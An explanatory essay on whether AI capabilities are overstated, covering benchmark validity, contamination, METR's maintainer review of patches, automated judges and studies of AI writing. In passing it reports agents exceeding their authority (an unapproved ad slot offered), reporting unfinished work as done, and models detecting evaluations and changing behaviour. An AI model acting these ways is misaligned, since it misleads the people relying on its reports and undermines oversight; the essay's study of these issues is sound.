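# Are AI capabilities overstated? Evidence from writing, image editing and agent tasks, and what it says about escape from control and deception

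## What does it mean to say that AI capabilities are overstated?

Developers, researchers and buyers judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let people compare systems. In autumn 2026, many of these tests had become too easy for the leading systems, which had begun to settle famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. In the same weeks, researchers published tests of ordinary office work that those systems often failed.

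OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates both sides of this contrast. On 23 November 2026, three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, which the field had sought for decades. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), they credited the main ideas to the model. That month, *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model the job of a television programming director in a simulated company. In two of three attempts, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved. Across 100 such tasks, its single-attempt pass rate was 68.2%, the highest among eleven models.

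People who call AI capabilities overstated may mean that benchmark scores overstate how well AI performs in actual work, or that companies and commentators claim more than the scores show. They may also mean that those who warn about AI escaping control or deceiving people credit it with abilities it lacks. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true while the others are false.

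### Terms

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants on 100 everyday tasks. The tasks and the rules for passing them make up the benchmark. One task, choosing a restaurant for a group dinner, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The files contain a listing that shows one restaurant as open and an email that mentions a private hire there the same evening. Another restaurant has a free table, but at a more distant branch.

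Capability means what a system can do under favourable conditions, even if it usually doesn't. A model that picks the right restaurant on one attempt in three has the capability. Real-world performance means what a system achieves on actual work, with that work's context, tools and standards. In the restaurant example, that means whether the guests get a table they can reach and afford. Koc and colleagues measured something in between, because they drew their tasks from patterns in more than 10 million real requests, but developers built the mailboxes and files.

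Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. If an assistant knows why one guest avoids alcohol, its skill at booking tables doesn't show whether it will tell the others. *PropensityBench* (2025) separates propensity from capability by giving models mock tools that stand in for dangerous abilities, so the result depends on whether a model chooses to use them.

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as files, a browser or a desktop. An assistant that searches the mailbox, compares bookings and writes a recommendation is acting as an agent, while a chatbot that only lists good restaurants is not. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In the dinner task, the scaffold opens the files and passes their text to the model.

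A system has jagged capability when it is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey with data up to March of that year, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also reports that the best model on a clock-reading test read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

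### Evidence for and against each claim

One claim is that benchmark scores exceed performance at work. This is supported when a system scores well on a test of some kind of work but fails to meet the standards of the people who pay for that work. Field studies, which examine AI in people's actual jobs, weaken the claim if they find gains as large as the scores would suggest. Simulated offices provide weaker evidence than either, though they are closer to work than exam questions are.

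Two of these simulations seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the top models score 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Barres and colleagues sorted their checks by the source of the difficulty. Agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone with the material they had, but 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people, such as whose approval they needed. A benchmark of office software alone would therefore overestimate how well an agent fills an office job, even if every score on it were accurate.

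The claim that companies and commentators overstate AI capabilities is about how results are reported, so it could be true even if benchmarks predicted performance at work perfectly. Stanford HAI notes cases that support it, in which outside testers measured lower scores than the developer had announced. It also describes how Meta was criticised in 2025 for using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb a public ranking, a criticism Meta disputed. Commentators can also overstate a sound result. The Artificial Analysis article calls browser-based office work solved in its title, based on 52 tasks in three programs, but it also notes that models that misread a page usually report the work as done anyway.

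Claims that outsiders have checked and confirmed are evidence against the view that AI capabilities are overstated. Mathematics has the clearest examples, because AI companies now publish many proofs in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, published on 20 November, Aaronson (2026) noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn. How much to doubt a company's announcement depends a good deal on how easily others can test it.

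If well-equipped models repeatedly fail at the steps that an escape or a deception would require, such as breaking into a computer or keeping a false story consistent, that would support the claim that warnings about escape or deception assume abilities the models lack. Success at those steps would count against it. A botched advertising schedule is relevant only to the extent that scheduling and escape require the same ability. Some office failures do not come from a lack of ability. When Barres and colleagues gave models more reasoning effort, failures to do something required fell by 30%, but failures to avoid something forbidden fell by only 10%.

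A warning that AI will deceive people also assumes that models have a propensity to deceive, not just the ability. A model able to deceive might seldom do so, and a model that behaves well in a test might not behave well in use. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real deployment, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This especially weakens test results that suggest a low propensity for harmful behaviour.

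### The inference from a score to work

All of these arguments rely on the same inference from test results. A tester runs a system on a sample of tasks under certain conditions, grades the output by a rule and publishes the share that passed. Readers then treat this share as a forecast of success on a much wider class of tasks. The sample, the conditions and the grading can each make that forecast too high or too low.

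A sample of tasks overstates a model's ability when the tasks are tidier than real ones, or when the model's training data included the questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. But many recent samples tend to understate it, because they favor tasks that models find hard. Barres and colleagues started with 3,354 candidate tasks and kept 100, each of which at least one of four leading models had failed at least once. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) likewise describes 100 software tasks selected for their difficulty to current models. The best model earned 67.3% of the available credit, and would presumably do better on ordinary programming work.

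Test conditions matter as much. Barres et al. concede that simulated colleagues may be more patient than real ones, which would raise scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, so tests before release can miss them. Tests may also underrate a model if the tester doesn't get its best performance. Elicitation is the effort to get that performance through prompts, tools and budget, and it includes the choice of scaffold. On the same 100 tasks in ShellBench, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in one scaffold and 53.2% in another, so a tester who tried only the second would have underrated it by more than eleven points.

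Grading also introduces error. Barres and colleagues used an AI model as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of two human reviewers on 150 runs. In all eight disagreements, the judge had passed a run that the reviewers failed, so the published scores may be slightly high. The dinner task had a strict rule that the assistant must name the files behind its choice, and most attempts failed only because they didn't do so. Many of those attempts would satisfy someone who only wanted a restaurant, though not someone who had to defend the choice to a treasurer.

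### Why a figure needs a date, a model and a standard

The same set of runs can support a headline about success or failure, depending on the measure. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed coding agents in a simulated software company, where they had to find out from colleagues what to build. The two leading models passed about 63% of the software tests but finished fewer than 8% of the assignments. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), from a German trade site, names the models as Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 7 of 101 assignments, and GPT-6 Astra, which completed 8.

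| Test, late 2026 | Systems | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner task, Koc and colleagues | 19 models | Right restaurant: 828 of 846 attempts | Every check passed: 220 of 846 attempts |
| Software assignments, Xuan | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | About 63% of tests passed | Under 8% of assignments complete |
| Office workdays, Barres and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra | 84.0% of tasks solved at least once in three attempts | 50.0% solved in all three |

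In the last row, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 50.0% all three times. If it had the same 68.2% chance on every task and every attempt, those figures would be about 97% (1 − 0.318³) and 32% (0.682³). The model handles some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so its average is a poor guide to how it will do on any particular task. *When Agents Fail* (2026) gives a similar example from programming, in which a model and harness had a best-of-four success rate 19.4 points above their average.

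AI scores should also be compared with human results. Professionals who did the office workdays alone fully passed 6.2% of them, but they were working at an unfamiliar company and on a clock running eight times faster than real time. Those handicaps make the comparison unfair to the people, but a score of 50% does not by itself show that an agent performs worse than a human worker.

Capabilities vary widely between models. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the others completed less than 20%. A claim about "AI agents" that doesn't name a model could rest on either result. Dates also matter because scores change quickly. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, so anyone still quoting the lower figure would understate accuracy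 by more than 50 points.

### The main positions

People who think benchmarks overstate AI capabilities point to incentives as well as results. Developers have reason to tune a model for a score that helps sell it, and a test that isolates one task leaves out the colleagues, approvals and half-stated requirements around it. For example, 31% of the requirements that Xuan's agents reported as complete failed their tests. But much of the best evidence for this view comes from newer benchmarks, which are themselves samples of tasks, often chosen to be hard, with their own conditions and grading rules.

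Others hold that AI keeps surpassing sceptics' expectations. At a dinner on 19 November 2026, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years off; news of the proof came the next morning. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argues that anyone who assumes AI is limited to a fixed list of achievements is reasoning from a bad premise. Similarly, the top models saturated Artificial Analysis's office benchmark before it could serve its purpose. These cases are a good reason to doubt claims that AI will never do something, but they don't show when any particular weakness will end.

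A third group thinks both sides are right about different tasks. Mowshowitz also belongs to this group, because he concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra is more intelligent than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but less useful in several ways. His conclusion is consistent with the results on ShellBench, where GPT-6.2 Astra passed 58.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5%.

The second and third groups disagree about whether the remaining weaknesses will shrink as models improve in general. Barres and colleagues compared 15 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Success on most of their checks correlated strongly with the index (0.87, where 1 is a perfect match), but success at keeping information confidential correlated only weakly (0.30). The weak correlation is based on only 36 checks, the ones on which human reviewers and the automated judge agreed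 least, and the strongest models still leaked less than the weakest. If it holds up in larger samples, a model's progress in mathematics would be a poor guide to whether it will keep a colleague's information confidential.

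## Why can a benchmark score overstate what a model does at work?

How well a benchmark score reflects an ability that matters at work depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly. A model could do well on the word problems without being very good at multi-step reasoning, and a metric can miss faults that a person would notice.

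### A review of 445 benchmarks

The Oxford Internet Institute led that study, the largest systematic review of the subject at the time. The researchers searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for new language model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same questions about each of the 445 that qualified.

| What the reviewers checked | Share of benchmarks |
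|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The reviewers also judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the review, describes how a weak definition can mislead people. When a model scores well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, they may conclude that it has a doctor's expertise, although passing exams is a small part of what doctors do.

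The review covers academic papers up to 2024, so it leaves out tests published by companies themselves and the simulated-office tests of 2026. Its categories also involved judgement. When second reviewers rechecked 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The figures for statistics and realism are so low that they would still be low after allowing for that much disagreement.

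### Contamination

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on vast amounts of public text. A model may therefore have seen the questions and answers, or similar ones, and can then score well by recalling them. Bean and colleagues consider this likely even when developers act in good faith. The risk is higher for tests built from older material, and 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed drew on human exams or other existing sources.

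The usual check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Researchers did this for GSM8K and found significant drops, which Bean and colleagues read as a likely sign of contamination. Scores can also fall because the new questions are slightly harder, so the check needs some measure of difficulty.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on the strategy video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old and much discussed online, and on its sequel, released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original game's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but top human players' win rate rises only from an estimated 85% to about 95%. Relative to them, the model did no worse on the sequel, about which it had less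 prior knowledge, so such knowledge probably doesn't explain most of its score.

Some recent evidence also suggests that models don't simply recite answer keys. In December 2026, two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder compared 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice test. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the answer the models shared was correct in 61 of the resolved cases. A model that had memorised the key would have repeated its errors. Those errors lower good models' scores by only about one percentage point (63 of 5,406 questions).

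### Training aimed at the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train for the test, for example by having the model practise many problems in the same format. The score then reflects familiarity with that kind of task as well as underlying ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by giving every model the same preparation for each test. Model rankings on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA, differed substantially before this preparation and agreed much better after it, which suggests that some models' original rankings had depended on earlier practice.

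A benchmark score can overstate what a model does at work even when no one intends to game the test. Bean and colleagues point out that when a whole field works to improve one score, it keeps the techniques that suit that benchmark. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the industry has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to build meaningful tests. Developers also sometimes tune models to a benchmark deliberately, as in the dispute over Meta's specialised variants of Llama 4.

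The same pressure has also produced real progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) profiles the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". A neural network's 2012 win on ImageNet, an image-classification test, started the current era of AI research. Working towards a test can build a general ability, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the gain is general.

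### Tasks that are easy to grade

Testers need to grade thousands of answers cheaply, so they prefer tasks with answers that a program can check. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching against an answer key for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used no other method. Much paid work has no answer key, so a client or colleague looks at the result and decides whether to accept it.

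Software offers a good way to measure the difference, because the same code can go through both automated tests and human review. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The model writes a patch (a change to the code), and a program runs tests on it. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the patch before merging it into the main version.

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. The patches came from five models: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged,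 and accepted only 68% of them.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68% to correct for reviewers' strictness, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Before this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score. After it, the gap was still 24.2 points on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the automated tests on about 58% of the issues, while the maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23%.

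The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in patches that had passed. With Claude 4 Opus, many of the failures were for poor code quality instead of failed tests, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

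Better instructions could probably fix many of the style problems, as METR says. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the problem is more serious than one with poor style, because someone relying on the score would believe the work was done.

The maintainers in the study worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the gap for the leading models of late 2026 could be quite different. The study is also weak evidence that the gap is widening. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models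 that had been the best at their release.

### Tasks that arrive complete

Work often begins with finding out what someone wants. A benchmark usually skips this step, since its makers must state the task fully enough to grade the result. On SWE-bench Verified, as Epoch AI explains, the model receives a description of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. This is partly realistic, but a developer would often ask questions before starting. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, such issues come from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and don't always form clean, isolated tasks.

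CoworkerBench, described earlier, restored this step. Its agents did much worse on checks that depended on other people than on checks they could pass alone. The same agents faced both kinds of check in the same workdays, so differences in general ability can't explain the gap.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks, with a workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on more open-ended ones, such as designing an informative experiment. Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, but this is the pattern we would expect if high benchmark scores depend partly on complete instructions.

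### The best of several settings or attempts

A benchmark score can be affected by the prompts, tools, scaffold and temperature (a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary) that the tester chooses. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests in which one model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. The range is wider for agents. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

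When a developer tries several configurations and publishes the highest result, the score is accurately reported, but it partly reflects luck and describes a setup that customers may not use. Differences in setup also make scores harder to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, by the person who wrote OpenAI's post on the faults of SWE-bench Verified, says that readers compare a new score with the last one even though the two often come from fundamentally different conditions.

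Repeated attempts can raise a score much further, as they did for GPT-6.2 Astra on the office workdays. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, but less than a 1% chance of succeeding all four times. The 76% figure would be fair for a user who can recognise a good answer, such as a programmer with reliable tests. Someone who wants legal advice usually can't tell which of four answers is right, so 30% would be the relevant figure.

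Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam applies the stricter standard by measuring how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model reached 92.4%. Small error rates add up quickly under this standard. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering it correctly 100 times in a row.

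### Audits of benchmarks

Buyers can rarely check all of this themselves, but some organisations now do it for them. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project that Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Of the eight benchmarks in the batch announced on 23 October, Epoch AI rated one Verified and three Flawed, and did not have enough information to judge the other four. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are.

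A flawed benchmark can also produce scores that are too low. OpenAI notes that the tests attached to a real code change sometimes reject valid solutions because they were written to check one particular solution. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a public test set that lets some incorrect solutions pass, which makes scores too high. An auditor has to establish which kind of fault has the larger effect before anyone can say that a score overstates ability.

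Audits can also go out of date. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, and called that rate relatively low. OpenAI later reported significant problems with the same benchmark, and says such flaws are now easier to detect, partly because more capable models can help find them.

### An automated judge of freelance work

Models could grade tasks that have no answer key, if their grades were accurate. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tested this on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in which people decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Human grading is slow and expensive, so the researchers built an automated judge to see whether it could replace the human graders.

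The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the judge as an agent based on a leading model. The judge opened the AI's and the professional's files in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers calibrated it on four older systems: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of those systems' work overall, so the researchers adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about 3%. They then used the judge, with the same threshold, on two newer models it had never graded.

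| Systems | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, used for calibration | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overestimated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of about 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by about 2.3. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results, so a slightly different calibration wouldn't have solved the problem.

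Their explanation is that grading this work takes much the same skill as doing it. To assess a 3D model, the judge has to open the project in the right program, use it competently and inspect the geometry. Using a computer this way is among current agents' weakest skills. A judge that can't do it reliably has to go by what is easy to see, such as a finished image, which may look good even if the 3D model is poor.

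This would also explain why the calibration failed only on newer models. Older systems often produced work with obvious faults, so a threshold set on that work didn't need to catch subtle ones. As models improve, more of their failures look like successes on a quick check. If that is right, a judge has to be recalibrated for each new generation of models, which requires the human grading it was meant to replace.

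Automated graders do better when they can find the evidence by reading. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on detecting errors in policy evaluation papers. On the part of the benchmark with a single error per paper, one model caught 99% of the errors in July 2026, up from around 30% for the best models eighteen months earlier. A grader can also object to sound work, which the paper measured separately, so a high catch rate alone doesn't show that a model grades well. Still, the result suggests that the Center for AI Safety's finding applies mainly to work that a grader must open, operate or look at closely, and that it could change quickly.

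### What a correct ranking with wrong levels allows

Despite its errors, the judge ranked the models almost as people did. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, where 1 means they are identical. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of five, for example, would give 0.90. The judge also placed both new models well above the older ones, as the human evaluators had.

Such a ranking shows that Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.6 at these projects, and a developer could use the judge to check whether a new version has improved. But it doesn't show how often a client would accept the work. A company that relied on the judge's figure and gave Opus 4.8 a hundred such projects would expect about 19 usable results and get about 8.

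The judge's scores are also unreliable for measuring differences between models and rates of progress. Success rose about sixfold from the older systems to Opus 4.8 by the judge's scores, but only about two and a half times by people's. The two new models were 0.9 points apart in the judge's scores and 2.1 points apart in people's. A forecast of when AI will complete half of these projects would therefore be much too early if it used the judge's scores, even though the judge ranked the models roughly correctly.

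### Do scores at least track usefulness in order?

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all of this and reply that most users only need to know which model is better. There is good evidence for their view. *SHELF* (2026) tested 24 embedding models, which convert text into numbers for searching and sorting, on artificial library records and on two collections of real ones. The artificial test ranked the models much as the real collections did, by a standard for agreement set in advance for most of the comparisons. Sorting library records is far from most office work, but the result shows that a ranking can carry over to real material when the scores don't. METR also doesn't claim that people should stop using benchmarks to compare models.

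However, the order does depend on which questions the test contains. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the mix of questions drawn from a larger pool. The average model's accuracy varied over a range of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. In more than half of the comparisons between two ways of choosing the questions, a model's rank differed significantly. Similarly, in October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in fourth place. Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated, Dealing a Major Blow* that it lost that place about a week later, when the index was updated.

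Large gaps between models are therefore more trustworthy than small ones, and a ranking is most useful when the test resembles the buyer's work. A ranking based only on automated tests would miss, for example, GPT-5's weaker code quality in METR's study.

An employer deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know if the best available model is good enough, and a ranking doesn't show that. In November 2026, Epoch AI repeated its test of real work with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

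## How well does AI write?

AI writes well by some standards and poorly by others. A text can read smoothly and have no language errors but still get its facts wrong. It can be accurate but unoriginal. It can also be well written but fail the person who asked for it, such as when a manager needs a recommendation and gets a survey of the options.

Fluency is the least disputed strength of AI writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts and couldn't reliably tell the writing of six models from that of humans. AI prose does have regular features, but other models spot them much better than most readers do. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts that AI had written in full and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts.

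### Imitating well-known authors

Literary quality is harder to test, because good readers disagree about it. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The writers received 20 samples of each author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

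The researchers then showed pairs of passages, one human and one AI, to the 28 writers and to 516 general readers with college degrees. The judges didn't know which was which, and no writer judged their own work. For quality, the judges chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. In a second condition, the AI passages came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, each on the complete works of one of 30 living authors.

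| AI passages from | Question | Trained writers: odds ratio (AI's share of wins) | General readers: odds ratio (AI's share of wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | Closer style | 0.16 (about 29%) | 1.06 (about 51%) |
| Prompted models | Better written | 0.13 (about 27%) | 1.82 (about 57%) |
| Fine-tuned models | Closer style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned models | Better written | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

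An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI passages. The ratios look more extreme than the win rates because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If the AI wins 74% of pairs, the ratio is (0.74/0.26) ÷ (0.26/0.74), or about 8. The paper gives the win rates for the fine-tuned models, and the same formula gives the others.

When the model had only a prompt, trained writers preferred the human passage about three times in four. After the model was fine-tuned on a novelist's work, they chose the AI passage in 74% of comparisons on style and 58% on quality. A general assistant has a default voice, full of clichés, which trained writers recognise and dislike. Fine-tuning replaces much of that voice with the novelist's. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

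Among the prompted passages, trained writers were less likely to choose those with higher Pangram AI-detection scores, while general readers' choices were much less related to the score. Fine-tuning greatly weakened the link between score and choice. Cliché density accounted for only 16.4% of that link before fine-tuning and a statistically insignificant 1.3% afterwards.

The fine-tuned models also had more to learn from, since they trained on an author's complete works while the human writers saw 20 samples. Neither side had to decide what should happen in the passage. The human writers were imitating another author, which isn't how most of them would choose to write. The study shows that a specially trained model can write a convincing page in a known style, but not that it can develop its own style or plan a novel.

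### Newer models and longer texts

Several blind comparisons have since used newer models. In March 2026, The New York Times published a quiz with five pairs of short passages, comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. According to SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine*, more than 86,000 people took it. The majority for AI was small, but with so many votes it is unlikely to be due to chance. FlowingData (2026) objects that such short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and expects longer ones would favour human writers.

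Psychologists at Villanova University compared three complete short stories by people with three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that 1,682 adults each read one of the six, and some were given false information about who wrote it. They rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). But six stories is a very small sample, and three other human stories might have been rated higher.

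Participants in *Bot or not*, the preprint of the same research, also rated a story higher when they believed that a person had written it. *Lit bots beware*, from the University of Michigan, tested several ways to reduce this penalty, such as presenting the story as a collaboration, and none worked reliably. A blind vote may therefore overestimate how much people would like an AI-written text if they knew its origin.

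There is less evidence on long texts. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports on a blind test that the fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran in August 2025 with eight stories of about 350 words, in which readers preferred the AI ones. Lawrence (2025) expected humans to clearly win with 20,000-word novellas, but couldn't find enough authors or readers to test this. A researcher from the Chakrabarty study told the University of Michigan School of Information that the result on imitating style would probably extend to longer works, because voice becomes apparent quickly. Both could be right, since a novella can keep a consistent voice while its plot stops making sense.

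*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) tested literary translation with excerpts of about 8,000 words, closer to the length of a real reading session. Agents based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 translated the openings of 15 recent novels from French, Polish and Japanese into English, and 15 avid readers compared these with the published human translations. The readers preferred to continue with the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, a majority small enough to be due to chance.

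When the same readers compared the versions side by side in passages of about 300 words, they chose the human translation in 522 of 772 cases (68%), a statistically significant preference. The quality of the AI translations also varied more within a single book. Still, readers were moderately or strongly willing to continue after 54% of AI readings, compared with 66% for the human translations. The original novelist supplied the plot and characters, so the test measured how well the agents handled prose over many pages, but not how well they could invent a story.

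### What readers and automated judges reward

These votes partly depend on what the judges look for. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how images or sentence structure served the whole piece. Prompted models are good at flow and clarity, so a vote among general readers favours them.

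In the main study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers also hardly agreed with each other on the quality of prompted passages. Their agreement was 0.08, barely above chance, compared with 0.41 among trained writers. With so little agreement, a 57% majority shows a slight average preference, and we can't infer from it which text is better for a particular reader.

Voters can favour a longer answer simply because it has more chances to include something they wanted and looks like more effort, while its errors take time to find. Automated judges can have the same bias. AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares pairs of answers, gained a correction for length in 2024 because the uncorrected scores favoured longer answers.

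In the translation study, all the automatic measures that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including AI judges, favoured the AI translations, while readers favoured the human ones. Length can't explain this, because the AI excerpts averaged 7,676 words and the human ones 7,623. Readers also rated the human versions as smoother, so the AI judges weren't simply rewarding a smoothness that readers enjoyed too.

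*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared an automated judge's scores with human readers' scores for 15 long AI-written stories. The correlation was 0.55 for overall scores but only 0.38 for style and creativity, and the judge's scores averaged 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. The human readers also disagreed with each other about style, so no judge could have matched them all.

One possible cause is that training a raw model to be an assistant also teaches it to prefer predictable prose. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this with seven versions of small open models and 1,400 very short stories. The training made the models' writing more predictable but barely changed which stories they preferred as judges. This casts some doubt on the explanation, though larger models could behave differently.

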